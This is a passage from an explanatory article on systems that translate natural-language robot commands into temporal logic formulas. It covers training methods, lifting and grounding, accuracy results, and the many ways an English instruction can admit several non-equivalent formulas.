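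Exact matching also works only if the reference formula is right. The paper's table of examples pairs "Go to the blue room but avoid the red room" with F B ∧ ¬G R. But ¬G R requires only that the robot be outside the red room at some point, so a robot that drives through the red room on its way to the blue one satisfies the formula. "Never in the red room" would be G ¬R. The mistake may be only in the printed table, but if the training data contains it too, a model that learns it is scored as correct.

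### Learning from what a robot did

In *Learning a natural-language to LTL executable semantic parser for grounded robotics* (2020), Wang, Ross and colleagues trained a parser without formulas in the training data. Each training example consists of a command and three demonstrations, which are sequences of actions in small grid worlds with fruit to pick up and landmarks to visit. The parser proposes formulas for the command, and a planner that can already carry out LTL formulas helps to score them. The planner does not receive the command.

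The scoring has two steps. First, the system converts the proposed formula into an automaton and runs the demonstrations through it. If the automaton rejects any of them, the score is zero. Otherwise, the system goes through the demonstrations action by action and asks how likely the planner would have been to take the same action if it had been pursuing the proposed formula. The score is the average of these probabilities:

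R(φ) = (1/k) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ p(aᵢⱼ | φ, earlier actions, world i)

Here k is the number of demonstrations, nᵢ is the number of actions in demonstration i, and aᵢⱼ is the j-th of those actions.

The second step penalises formulas that are too permissive. Suppose the command is "go to the tree", and in the only demonstration the robot takes three steps to a tree although a house is closer. The demonstration doesn't satisfy F flag, so that formula scores zero. It satisfies both F tree and F (tree ∨ house). A planner pursuing F tree might give the three steps probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, for a score of 0.8. A planner pursuing F (tree ∨ house) would usually head for the house, so it might give the same steps 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, for a score of 0.3. (The numbers are invented.) Training then makes high-scoring formulas more probable. Another network is trained to reconstruct the command from the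 encoder's output, which makes the encoder less likely to discard parts of the command.

Six paid annotators with no robotics background wrote 1,000 sentences describing what robots did, using 266 different words. In the best results, the parser's proposed formula accepted all three demonstrations 83 per cent of the time, and the planner behaved correctly in 43 per cent of the environments. Wang and colleagues think the first figure overstates the parser's ability and the second understates it. On machine-generated commands, for which they had reference formulas, at most 8.7 per cent of the proposed formulas were equivalent to the reference. A network trained on sentence–formula pairs reached 91.3 per cent.

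Part of the problem is that a demonstration can fit more than one formula. A robot that is always at the tree is also eventually at the tree, so any demonstration of G tree also fits F tree. Likewise, any demonstration of "the apple and the pear" fits "the apple or the pear". The planner's probabilities should separate such pairs, but didn't reliably. The reference formulas had an average score of 0.369, compared with up to 0.392 for the formulas that the parser proposed, so the scoring favoured some wrong answers. More demonstrations helped a little, as the share of equivalent formulas rose from 2 to 14 per cent with seven per command instead of three.

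Prohibitions would be even harder to learn this way. If a robot stays out of the laboratory in three demonstrations, it may be obeying a rule, or it may have no reason to go in. Wang and colleagues left negation out of their target language because people rarely produced sentences that needed it. Their parser therefore cannot produce the knocking rule, which begins with ¬enter.

### Letting a language model write the sentences

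Turning a formula into English is much easier than turning English into a formula. In *Data-Efficient Learning of Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translators*, Pan, Chou and Berenson (2023) use this to generate training data. They start with a list of propositions and a list of formula shapes, and fill the shapes with every suitable combination of propositions. A simple program, or in harder cases a template written by a person, turns each formula into stiff, structured English. GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, then rephrases each sentence in ten ways. The researchers then fine-tune BART, a smaller language model, on the results, meaning they continue its training on this task.

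No dataset needed more than twelve human annotations. The researchers then tested the translator on commands written by people, including the 3,382 from the 2018 work, and counted how often its output exactly matched the reference formula.

| Model and training data | Drone | Coloured rooms | Pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, human-written commands | 91% | 98% | 96% |
| BART, synthetic commands with paraphrases | 69% | 78% | 81% |
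| BART, synthetic commands without paraphrases | 29% | 53% | 80% |
| Gopalan and colleagues' network, synthetic commands with paraphrases | 22% | 53% | 32% |

Paraphrasing made a large difference in the first two domains. In the third, all five formulas have the same structure, so the model only has to identify the objects. The last row shows that the data alone is not enough. Unlike the older network, BART had learned a great deal about English before training on any commands.

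A paraphrase can also change the meaning. One structured sentence is a command to visit the blue or the red room and then the yellow one, which in LTL is F ((blue ∨ red) ∧ F yellow). In one of GPT-3's paraphrases, the robot can reach the yellow room only if it passes through the blue or the red one. Read strictly, this is a precedence rule like the one about knocking, (¬yellow) W (blue ∨ red), and a robot that never moves satisfies it. But the synthetic data pairs the paraphrase with the original formula, so the model learns to translate a condition on reaching a room as a command to go there.

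Chen, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *NL2TL*, also generated formulas at random and had GPT-3 describe them, but they dealt with such drift by having annotators edit each sentence to fit its formula. This took about 150 person-hours for 15,108 pairs and raised accuracy by around ten percentage points compared with the uncorrected sentences. Many random formulas describe things that nobody would ask for, so the researchers added a second procedure in which GPT-3 translates its own sentence back into a formula, which replaces the original. This tends to turn formulas too strange to express in English into more sensible ones, and annotators could check 120 pairs an hour instead of 80.

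### Separating the logic from the places

A translator trained only on commands about coloured rooms can't reliably translate one about a bank, even though "go to the red room, but only after the blue room" has the same logic as "go to the shop, but only after the bank". Lifting addresses this by hiding the names before translation. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents Lang2LTL, a system based on this idea. In the command "Go to the store on Main Street, but only after visiting the bank", the names to hide are "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".

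1. **Find the referring phrases.** GPT-4, prompted with a few worked examples, copies out "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".
2. **Replace them with placeholders.** The command becomes "Go to A, but only after visiting B."
3. **Translate.** T5, a small language model fine-tuned for the purpose, produces the lifted formula F A ∧ ((¬A) U B).
4. **Ground the phrases.** The system computes an embedding for each phrase and for each entry in a map database. An embedding is a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system links each phrase to the entry with the most similar embedding, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Here the store is *walmart* and the bank is *chase*.
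5. **Substitute.** The final formula is F walmart ∧ ((¬walmart) U chase).

The first half of the formula, F walmart, requires a visit to the store, and the second half rules out visiting it before the bank. Because the store visit is required, U has the same effect here as W in the knocking rule.

With lifting, the translation model needs at most ten operators and five placeholders, no matter how many shops the city has. Adding a landmark requires only a new database entry, and the same model can learn from commands in very different domains. Liu and colleagues began with 1,156 commands and 47 lifted formulas, then swapped the placeholders to produce 49,655 sentences and 2,125 formulas.

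Lang2LTL translated and grounded 81.8 per cent of commands correctly in 21 cities for which it had no training commands. This test was probably easier than real use, because GPT-4 had written the landmark descriptions from the same database entries that the system then had to find. Accuracy was 49.4 per cent on outdoor commands that another team had collected from crowd workers. On the coloured rooms dataset, Lang2LTL reached 78.3 per cent without training on it, compared with 95.5 per cent for the 2018 network trained on it and 2.6 per cent for CopyNet, an earlier translator that also used lifting and was not trained on that dataset.

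Lifting doesn't help with unfamiliar logic. Liu and colleagues tested this by withholding some lifted formulas from training, and then entire types of formula. Accuracy fell in both tests and was lowest in the second. The fine-tuned language models had been the most accurate on familiar formulas, but their accuracy fell the most. A translator trained on visits, sequences and prohibitions but no precedence rules may mistranslate the knocking rule, even if it identifies the office and the door correctly. Grounding can also go wrong. If a city has two branches of the same coffee chain and the database doesn't distinguish them, Lang2LTL picks one at random.

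The researchers also ran Lang2LTL on a four-legged robot in two indoor spaces, after further fine-tuning on 120,000 compound commands. It correctly grounded 52 commands, including 12 that were impossible to satisfy, which the planner detected and stopped. They also tested Code as Policies, in which a language model writes a Python program for the robot. It produced acceptable behaviour for 23 of the 52 commands and didn't explicitly identify the impossible ones. The 52 appear to be the commands that Lang2LTL had got right, so this comparison is weak evidence of which system is more reliable overall. Liu and colleagues note that Code as Policies handled reworded commands better.

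NL2TL uses the same kind of pipeline. GPT-3 finds the phrases to replace with placeholders such as prop_1, and a fine-tuned T5 translates the rest. Together they correctly translated 95 to 97 per cent of commands about circuits, navigation and office email. Without lifting or fine-tuning, GPT-3 scored between 38 and 59 per cent on the same domains, and GPT-4 scored between 62 and 87 per cent in a small test. Both models are now several generations old, so these figures are mainly useful for explaining why researchers in 2023 preferred small specialised translators. Notation also affected accuracy. T5 reached 97.5 per cent when it wrote operators as English words between their arguments, as in "prop_1 until prop_2", but only 73.1 per cent when it wrote the operators first. Lang2LTL puts operators first because this makes brackets unnecessary.

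### Connecting the formula to a camera

Lang2LTL needs a map on which someone has already labelled the landmarks. LIMP, which Quartey, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models*, describe, builds the labels from the instruction. One of their examples asks the robot to bring a green plush toy to the whiteboard in front of it and to watch out for another robot in front of the toy. GPT-4 first writes an ordinary LTL formula about the objects, and then a more detailed one about the robot's skills:

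F (A ∧ F (B ∧ F (C ∧ ¬D ∧ F E)))

| Proposition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | the robot is near the green plush toy |
| B | it picks up the toy |
| C | it is near the whiteboard in front of the toy |
| D | it is near the other robot in front of the toy |
| E | it releases the toy at the whiteboard |

Each proposition combines a predicate (*near*, *pick* or *release*) with a description of an object. Descriptions can be nested, as in "the yellow cabinet above the fridge that is next to the stove".

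The robot has already moved around the space, recorded colour and depth images, and built a three-dimensional map from them. A vision-language model, which finds things in pictures from a verbal description, marks every plush toy, whiteboard and robot in those images. LIMP projects the marked pixels onto the map to give each object a position. It then applies tests such as "is in front of" or "is between" to the positions and discards the objects that don't fit the description. The result works as a labelling function for this one instruction. For example, *near* is true when the robot is within a certain distance of the selected object.

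The formula is weaker than the instruction because ¬D applies only at the moment when C is true. It therefore allows the robot to pass close to the other robot on the way, as long as the two are apart on arrival. The formula would need an "until" to rule this out. In practice, LIMP's planner keeps the robot away from the other one for the whole trip, because it treats the area around the other robot as an obstacle while planning the route to the whiteboard.

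On 39 instructions that combined spatial descriptions with constraints on order, LIMP produced a successful plan for 79 per cent. Two alternatives, in which GPT-4 either planned the steps directly or wrote code, each succeeded on 38 per cent. But on 25 instructions with complex wording from an earlier study, direct planning succeeded 96 per cent of the time and LIMP 76 per cent. Temporal logic seems to help when the order and the prohibitions are the hard part. Quartey and colleagues also warn that misidentified objects are the main source of error in grounding, and that LIMP assumes nothing has moved since the robot recorded its images.

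### Restricting what a model can write

A language model can choose any token in its vocabulary at each step, including tokens that make the formula meaningless, such as a second "and" straight after the first. Several of the systems above already blocked such tokens when the model produced its output. English, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, extended this to training. Their system, GraFT, keeps track of where it is in the formula and works out which tokens the grammar allows next. The full vocabulary has 32,182 tokens, but between 1 and 20 remain. GraFT sets the scores of all the others to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. If z(v) is the model's score for token v and V is the set of allowed tokens, the probability of an allowed token becomes

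p(v) = exp z(v) / Σ exp z(u), with the sum over the tokens u in V

Suppose a translator has written "(¬enter) W" and gives the next token these invented probabilities: 0.5 for *knock*, 0.2 for *enter*, 0.2 for a closing bracket and 0.1 for "and". The grammar excludes the last two, so the probability of *knock* rises to 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71, and that of *enter* to about 0.29. Training usually measures error as the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability. If *knock* is correct, the restriction lowers this error from 0.69 to 0.34. English and colleagues prove that the restriction can never increase the error. The model also doesn't have to learn to avoid tokens that the grammar already excludes.

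But *knock* is still exactly two and a half times as probable as *enter*. If *enter* had been more probable, the grammar would have allowed it, because (¬enter) W enter is well formed. That formula means the robot must not enter until it enters, which every trace satisfies, so the rule would forbid nothing.

GraFT also finds the referring phrases differently, using BERT, a language model that can label each word of a sentence in place. A model such as GPT-4 instead rewrites the whole sentence with placeholders and may alter it, for instance by dropping the word "eventually". BERT labels a word 0 if it belongs to no proposition, and otherwise gives it its proposition's number, from 1 to 5. In "Redirect the asset near 24th avenue. Follow if it leaves there", the words "asset" and "it" get the same number, as do "24th avenue" and "there". This solves a problem with pronouns that Liu and colleagues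 and Chen and colleagues had both left for later.

With 2,000 training examples, GraFT translated more than 99 per cent of commands correctly on each of three standard datasets. With 500, it scored between 85 and 98 per cent and beat NL2TL on all three. When fine-tuned on two of the datasets and tested on the third, GraFT scored only 63, 41 and 21 per cent, and NL2TL scored 60, 23 and 15. The three datasets contain only 39, 188 and 142 different formulas, so a translator can do well on a familiar dataset by matching each sentence to a formula it has already seen. The scores on unfamiliar datasets are a better guide to how it would handle a new user's rules.

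GinSign, another system from 2025, addresses grounding, which means linking phrases to the types and constants of the system that will use the formula. A grammar of temporal operators doesn't cover this. Suppose a building's software defines *office* and *laboratory* as rooms, *parcel* as an object and *enter* as an action that applies to rooms. A translator that respects these types can turn "go into the lab" into enter(laboratory), but not into enter(parcel) or a command to enter a room that doesn't exist. It can still produce enter(office), which has the right types but sends the robot to the wrong room.

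### Rules with distances and durations

LTL cannot directly represent the distance in "Stay two metres away from people". It can express the rule as G ¬too_close, but then the two metres are specified in the labelling function, not in the formula. LIMP handles *near* in the same way. This works if the distance never changes. A user who wants two metres in the corridor and one metre in the lift needs two propositions, and someone has to define both.

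Signal temporal logic (STL) puts the numbers into the formula. It describes quantities that vary over continuous time, such as a robot's speed or its distance from a person, and its basic statements are comparisons. If d is the distance to the nearest person in metres, the rule is

G (d ≥ 2)

The temporal operators can also carry a time interval. Chen and colleagues, who use STL for their translator, define them as follows:

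- F[a,b] φ is true at time t if φ is true at some time between t + a and t + b.
- G[a,b] φ is true at time t if φ is true at every time between t + a and t + b.
- φ U[a,b] ψ is true at time t if ψ is true at some time t′ between t + a and t + b, and φ is true at all times between t and t′.

With time in seconds, "after knocking, wait three seconds before you go in" becomes G (knock → G[0,3] ¬enter). Intervals also help with the earlier clash between the knocking rule and a call for help. The rule G (call → F[0,10] inside) gives the robot ten seconds after a call to get into the office, so it can obey both rules if it can knock and enter in that time.

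An STL formula also has a numerical score called robustness, which measures the margin by which a behaviour satisfies or violates it. For G (d ≥ 2), robustness is the smallest value of d − 2 over the run. If a robot's distances from the nearest person are 3.1, 2.4, 2.1 and 2.6 metres, the score is 0.1, so the robot obeyed the rule with ten centimetres to spare. A negative score means the robot broke the rule, and its size shows by how much. A planner can therefore prefer a route with a wide margin to one that only just complies. LTL doesn't allow this because its formulas are only true or false.

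Time bounds and thresholds pose different problems for a translator. Given "Stay two metres away from people for the first ten seconds", a system that works like NL2TL would replace the distance requirement with a placeholder and produce G[0,10] prop_1. The translation model must translate the ten seconds correctly because they are part of this lifted formula. The grounding step must turn the phrase that prop_1 stands for into d ≥ 2. The translator also needs the unit of time, because [0,10] could mean ten seconds or ten steps of the robot's control program.

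Training data for rules with time limits tends to be artificial. Chen and colleagues drew many of their intervals at random, so their sentences contain phrases people wouldn't say to a robot, such as "within the next 317 to 767 time units". T5 still translated 95 per cent of the circuit commands correctly, whose original formulas were in STL. GPT-4 translated 62 per cent of those commands correctly and 87 per cent of the navigation commands, which came from an LTL dataset. The two sets also differ in subject and vocabulary, so the gap doesn't prove that time limits caused the errors. Checking a formula against a grammar wouldn't catch a wrong number, since G[0,100] is as well formed as G[0,10].

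## Why can one sentence yield several formulas?

One sentence can have several correct translations because people leave open details that a formula has to fix, but most translation datasets pair each sentence with a single reference formula. Two formulas differ in meaning only if some trace satisfies one and violates the other. A short trace of this kind is often the easiest way to see what choosing between them involves.

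A sentence is ambiguous if a competent speaker could use it to mean any of several non-equivalent formulas. A translation error is a formula that matches none of these readings. Ambiguity and translation errors are easy to confuse because either can produce a formula that differs from the reference formula.

### "And" and the order of tasks

In "Go to the breakroom and report the location of the blue box", the word "and" may or may not set an order. Dzifcak and colleagues, whose 2009 parser computes formulas word by word, give a formula for each reading:

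F (at ∧ F report)

F at ∧ F report

Here *at* is true while the robot is in the breakroom, and *report* is true when it reports the location. The trace {report}, {at} satisfies the second formula but not the first, so a robot that follows the second may report a blue box it passes in the corridor. The action script for the first reading runs the two actions one after the other, while the script for the second runs them in parallel. English and colleagues translate a similar command, "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room", as a sequence and don't mention the other reading.

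Even a speaker who wants a sequence may have one of several kinds in mind. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) derived 22 formula patterns from 245 mission requirements in the robotics literature. Four of these patterns, each stricter than the last, fit the instruction to visit the kitchen and the office.

| Pattern | Formula | Trace that satisfies it but not the next pattern |
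|---|---|---|
| Visit | F kitchen ∧ F office | office, kitchen |
| Sequenced visit | F (kitchen ∧ F office) | office, kitchen, office |
| Ordered visit | the formula above ∧ ((¬office) U kitchen) | kitchen, corridor, kitchen, office |
| Strict ordered visit | the formula above ∧ ((¬kitchen) U (kitchen ∧ X ((¬kitchen) U office))) | – |

The last formula counts each moment in the kitchen as a visit, so a robot that stays there for two moments breaks the rule. Menghi and colleagues noticed the same problem in their pattern for strictly ordered patrols and added a variation that lets the robot stay in a location. They tested the catalogue on 441 further mission requirements and found most of them ambiguous.

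### What "until" requires

"Do not enter until you have knocked" could be (¬enter) U knock or (¬enter) W knock. As with the original knocking rule, the trace { }, { }, { }, in which the robot stays in the corridor, satisfies only the second formula. The speaker almost certainly means W. The precedence pattern in Specification Patterns' online catalogue uses W, but Menghi and colleagues' closest equivalent, "past avoidance", uses U.

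The choice matters more when the robot can't cause the second event. Menghi and colleagues' "wait" pattern has the form *here* U *c*, where *c* is the condition the robot waits for. If a translator uses it for "Wait here until I come back" and the person never returns, the robot violates the formula no matter how long it waits. Reactive synthesis would find no controller unless someone adds the assumption that the person returns. With W, the robot can satisfy the rule by staying where it is.

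Showing people the formula may not help them choose. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied how students and researchers understand LTL. Half of the 57 students in one round, and nine of the eleven in another, confused U with W. A user with the same confusion could read (¬enter) U knock and wrongly conclude that the robot never has to knock.

### Once or every time

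The formula (¬enter) W knock restricts only the first entry. Let *leave* be true when the robot leaves the office. The trace

{knock}, {enter}, {leave}, {enter}, {leave}, {enter}

satisfies the formula, so one knock in the morning lets the robot walk in all day. Someone who says "Knock before you enter the office" usually wants a knock on every visit. That reading needs a second part, which applies the rule again after each exit:

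((¬enter) W knock) ∧ G (leave → ((¬enter) W knock))

The trace above violates this formula at the second entry, because the robot has not knocked since it left. The automaton still needs only three states. The one change is that leaving the office now moves the automaton from *knocked* back to *not yet knocked*.

A translator could instead restart the rule at each entry, replacing the second part with G (enter → X ((¬enter) W knock)). The two versions disagree if the robot knocks on something while it is inside. In the trace {knock}, {enter}, {knock}, {leave}, {enter}, the knock inside the office permits the second entry under the entry-based version but not under the exit-based one. The entry-based version also wrongly penalizes a robot whose errand ends as it enters, because X is false at the last moment of a finite trace.

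People sometimes get the formula wrong even when the sentence clearly says that a rule applies every time. For example, Greenman and colleagues asked about a light that must go off in the next state *whenever* it is on. A missing G was the most common mistake in all three rounds in which they classified English-to-LTL errors, and at least one answer to every question had this mistake.

### "When" and "if"

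"When a person is in view, announce yourself" may describe a lasting condition, in which case the robot keeps announcing itself as long as the person is there:

G (person → announce)

Or it may describe a trigger, so that one announcement is enough when the person appears:

G ((¬person ∧ X person) → X announce)

The trace { }, {person, announce}, {person} satisfies only the second formula. If a person can already be in view at moment 0, the trigger version needs an extra clause. In the lexicon that Dzifcak and colleagues print, "when" has only the lasting meaning.

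The same choice arises with words that describe change. A requirement about a temperature that "rises above" 80 degrees may refer to the moment it crosses 80 or to the whole time it is higher. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), which includes a dataset of 28,880 sentences with STL formulas, treats such phrases as momentary events only if the requirement explicitly describes a change from one state to the other. This rule makes the labels consistent, but users may not follow it.

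Readers also disagree about how soon the response should come. Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, asked 104 people who work with software requirements to interpret twelve conditional sentences. Their answers for one sentence with "when" split as follows, where *e* is the event and *r* the response.

| When the response occurs | Formula | Readers |
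|---|---|---|
| at the same time | G (e → r) | 34 |
| immediately afterwards | G (e → X r) | 43 |
| at some indefinite later point | G (e → F r) | 19 |

The trace {e}, { }, {r} satisfies only the last of these. Readers disagreed much less about "while", which most took to mean that the two things happen at the same time. They disagreed mainly about whether "after" meant an immediate response or a later one.

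The survey found an even closer split over whether the response may occur without the event. "If someone knocks, open the door" may mean G (knock → open), which permits the robot to open the door at other times too, or G (knock ↔ open), which doesn't. The trace {open}, in which the door opens without a knock, satisfies only the first formula. Across all twelve sentences, 51 per cent of answers allowed the response without the event and 46.9 per cent ruled it out. The disagreement persisted even for sentences about a familiar subject, an automatic car door. Most respondents worked in Germany and 94 per cent were not native speakers of English, so the exact percentages may not apply to other groups.

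### The scope of "not", "all" and "while"

"Do not take all the cups" can mean that the robot should take none of them or that it should leave at least one. Suppose there are two cups, and *a* and *b* are true at the moments when the robot takes the first and the second. The two readings are

¬F a ∧ ¬F b

¬(F a ∧ F b)

and a robot that takes one cup, giving the trace {a}, satisfies only the second. It may be tempting to write the second reading as G ¬(a ∧ b), but this forbids only taking both cups at the same moment. The trace {a}, {b} satisfies it even though the robot has taken every cup. With these propositions the formula matches neither reading, so it is an error. It would be correct if *a* and *b* meant that the robot *has* each cup, because both would then be true after the second one.

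Requirements engineers have long warned that "all" with a plural noun may refer to each item separately or to the whole group. In an experiment reported in *How do Quantifiers Affect the Quality of Requirements?* (Winter, Femmer and Vogelsang, 2020), 10 per cent of participants misread an affirmative sentence of this kind, a rate not much worse than for the other quantifiers tested. Affirmative sentences were generally easier than negative ones, except with "all but".

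Longer phrases have scope as well. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, discuss the command "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". The condition about A may apply only to C, or to the whole task:

F[0,10] B ∨ (F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A)

F[0,10] (B ∨ C) ∧ G[0,10] ¬A

A robot that drives through A and reaches B after eight seconds satisfies only the first of the two formulas. Fushimi and colleagues' translator finds both by keeping several grammatical analyses of the sentence instead of just the best one.

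However, the translator uses one fixed meaning for "while", so both formulas require the robot to avoid A for the full ten seconds. The speaker may want it to avoid A only until it reaches B or C, which is written (¬A) U[0,10] (B ∨ C). A robot that reaches C after four seconds and first crosses A after seven satisfies this third formula but neither of the other two.

A sentence about what several agents can do may describe each agent separately or the group together. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, translate such sentences into alternating-time temporal logic. In this logic, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ means that the agents in group A have a strategy that guarantees φ whatever everyone else does. "The two robots can get the door open" could be ⟨⟨r1⟩⟩ F open ∧ ⟨⟨r2⟩⟩ F open, or just ⟨⟨r1, r2⟩⟩ F open. If the door is so heavy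 that it opens only when both robots push, the second formula is true and the first is false. No single trace can distinguish the two formulas, because they concern abilities. The paper's dataset has 1,100 examples, which two experts wrote by hand, and it stores two reference formulas when a sentence allows both readings.

### Which store, and where is "there"?

If a city has two stores, "Go to the store" may mean F store1 or F store2, and the trace {store2} satisfies only the second. The speaker may also be happy with either store, in which case the formula is F (store1 ∨ store2). The first two readings have the same lifted formula, F A, so a correct lifted translation can still send the robot to the wrong store.

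A word such as "there" can refer to more than one place named in a sentence, and each reading gives a different formula. In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) audited four translation datasets and found an example of this. With rooms substituted for its placeholders, the sentence tells the robot not to visit the kitchen before reaching the office, and after that to enter and remain "there". Both readings include (¬kitchen) U office. If "there" means the kitchen, theatypical formula also includes F (kitchen ∧ G kitchen), and if it means the office, F (office ∧ G office). The trace {office}, {kitchen} satisfies only the kitchen version, and {office}, {office} satisfies only the office version. The reference formula has the robot stay in the kitchen, but the sentence doesn't specify which room is meant. Saha and colleagues rewrote seven such sentences to name the place.

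Leaving words out can also make a sentence ambiguous. In one of Aruta and colleagues' examples, a drone can guarantee that "it" will eventually get back to base, and the rover "can too". This could mean that the rover can guarantee its own return or that it can guarantee the drone's. The reference formula is ⟨⟨Drone⟩⟩ F at_base ∧ ⟨⟨Rover⟩⟩ F at_base, which uses the same proposition in both halves and doesn't specify which vehicle is at the base. Separate propositions for the drone and the rover would distinguish the two readings.

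Sometimes the missing information is which letter stands for which of the robot's events or actions. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) gives the example of a sensor that must eventually calibrate after detecting an obstacle. The formula could be G (q → F s) or G (p → F r), depending on how the letters are defined. The English is clear enough, but a translator without those definitions has to guess.

### What the speaker leaves out

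Saha and colleagues found many unclear cases of order. One sentence tells the robot to go first to one place, then proceed to a second and stay there. With the kitchen as the first place and the office as the second, the looser reading is

F (kitchen ∧ F G office)

and the stricter one also requires (¬office) U kitchen. The trace {office}, {kitchen}, {office} satisfies only the looser formula, which is the one the dataset counts as correct. Saha and colleagues prefer the strict reading, on the grounds that the writer must have included "first" for a reason. That is plausible for a written specification, but people also use "first" casually to list errands. In the two datasets with this problem, the readings diverged for 60 sentences, or 31 per cent.

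Deadlines are often missing too. "Bring me the parcel" translates naturally as F deliver, and a robot that arrives three hours later satisfies it. If the speaker expected the parcel within ten minutes, the formula should be F[0,600] deliver, with time in seconds. The knocking rule has no time limit either, so a robot could knock at nine and walk in at five. To make a knock expire after thirty seconds, one can use an operator about the past, such as the one in Ye and colleagues' dataset. H[0,30] φ means that φ was true throughout the last thirty seconds, so the rule becomes

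G (enter → ¬H[0,30] ¬knock)

An entry is then allowed only if there was a knock in the last thirty seconds.

People also leave exceptions unstated because they assume others will understand them. Taken literally, "Never go into the laboratory" means G ¬lab, but the speaker may allow the robot in when there is a fire, and the formula is then G (lab → fire). The trace {fire, lab} satisfies only the second formula. A translator can't recover every exception from the sentence, and the speaker may not have thought of them all.

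Laws spell out many of their exceptions, but this makes them long. Saha and colleagues had four language-model generators translate sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words, and sentences from a standard dataset, which average nine. All the formulas generated for a text had the same meaning for 86.7 per cent of the short sentences but only 25 per cent of the legal texts. Some of this gap may come from the generators' mistakes on long texts rather than real ambiguity in the law.

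### Experts make mistakes too

Dzifcak and colleagues also wanted a version of the breakroom command in which the robot makes no report before it arrives. They wrote, in effect,

F (at ∧ F report ∧ ((¬report) U at))

Consider the trace {report}, {at}, {at, report}, in which the robot reports in the corridor, arrives in the breakroom, and then reports again. The formula should reject this trace but accepts it, because the outer F requires only one moment at which everything in the brackets is true, and moment 1 meets that requirement. The robot is in the breakroom then, and it reports at moment 2. The clause (¬report) U at is also true at moment 1, because *at* already holds and the clause's truth there doesn't depend on moment 0.

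In fact, the added clause excludes nothing. It is true whenever *at* is true, so the whole formula is equivalent to F (at ∧ F report). The repair is to move the clause outside the F:

((¬report) U at) ∧ F (at ∧ F report)

Now the clause applies from moment 0, when *report* is true and *at* is false, so the trace violates the formula. Menghi and colleagues' ordered visit has the same structure.

The proposition's wording also matters. Dzifcak and colleagues write *reported* in one place and *report* in another. If *reported* stays true after a report, then a robot that reports only in the corridor satisfies F (at ∧ F reported) when it arrives. The repaired formula still rules this out.

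Greenman and colleagues found a related mistake when they asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on at exactly one moment. Some people answered F (red ∧ X G ¬red). This formula only requires that the light be on at some moment and stay off afterward, so the trace {red}, { }, {red}, { } satisfies it even though the light is on twice. A correct version is (¬red) U (red ∧ X G ¬red). Fifteen students and four researchers made this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues also found the underlying assumption in a robotics paper.

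Fischbach and colleagues' own formalization also contains a slip. To express that a response must not occur without its event, they use G (¬e → ¬F r). On the trace { }, {e, r}, the response comes exactly when the event does, but the formula is false. The event hasn't happened at moment 0, so the formula forbids the response from then on. When the event and response are simultaneous, G (r → e) would be enough. The slip doesn't affect the survey's results, because the participants chose between descriptions in plain English.

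In each of two rounds of Greenman and colleagues' study, 47 per cent of students' English-to-LTL answers were wrong, as were 28 per cent of the answers from researchers who had used or studied LTL before. The team separately labelled formulas that were correct for a reasonable but unintended reading of the question. For example, "Blue will turn on" was supposed to mean F blue, but some students wrote ¬blue ∧ F blue, since a light that is already on can't turn on. Only 18 of the 285 student answers in the first of these rounds fell into this group, so most of the wrong formulas were real errors. After the team reworded some questions, one of the researchers' 58 answers did.

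Saha and colleagues audited four datasets and removed 18 sentence–formula pairs in total because the formula was wrong, was trivially true or false, or changed meaning on finite traces. The 60 sentences with an unclear order came from only two of the datasets. A translator that disagrees with a reference formula in those two may have chosen another legitimate reading.

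## How can an agent find out which formula was meant?

When a sentence has several correct readings, even a better translator can't always tell which one the speaker meant, because the sentence may not contain that information. The agent has to get it elsewhere, usually from the speaker. Researchers have tried several ways of asking, some of which require the user to know a lot of logic.

### Correcting the formula piece by piece

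*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that splits a translation into pairs, each linking a fragment of the sentence to part of the formula. The user corrects the pairs instead of rewriting the whole formula.

1. A language model receives the sentence, a short explanation of LTL and two worked examples. It writes the pairs and then the complete formula.
2. The tool repeats the query, three times in the experiments. It displays the most common version of each pair with a confidence score, and offers the alternatives in a menu.
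3. The user edits, adds or deletes pairs.
4. The tool puts the user's pairs into the next prompt as given translations, and the model writes the formula again. This continues until the user accepts the result.

The tool translated one test sentence, "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps," as G (a → X X b), which requires *b* exactly two moments after *a*. The expert who wrote the sentence meant G (a → (b ∨ X b)), which requires *b* at the same moment as *a* or the next. The trace {a}, { }, {b} satisfies only the tool's formula, and {a}, {b}, { } satisfies only the expert's. The user corrected the translation by changing the formula for "b must hold in the next two steps" to b ∨ X b, and the model then produced the intended formula.

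Five experts wrote 36 such sentences, choosing ones they expected to be hard for a neural translator. Using Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, the tool matched the expert's meaning on the first attempt for 16. Cosler and colleagues then fixed 15 of the other 20 by editing pairs, in at most three rounds each, which raised the total to 31, or 86 per cent. They translated the last five by hand. Two of these five have the same printed reference formula, ¬G ¬(a ∧ X a), which only requires *a* to be true at two consecutive moments at some point. But one of the two sentences seems instead to limit how long *a* may be false, and the other isn't comprehensible English, so the tool may not have caused either failure.

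The researchers made the corrections themselves, so the 86 per cent shows how well the tool works for someone who already knows the answer. In the example, a user has to notice that X X b is wrong and replace it with b ∨ X b. Someone who can do that knows much of the LTL needed to write the formula unaided. The result also depends on how well the model uses the corrections. With GPT-3.5, user corrections raised nl2spec's accuracy only from 33 to 58 per cent, according to figures quoted in *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026).

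### Asking about one concrete behaviour

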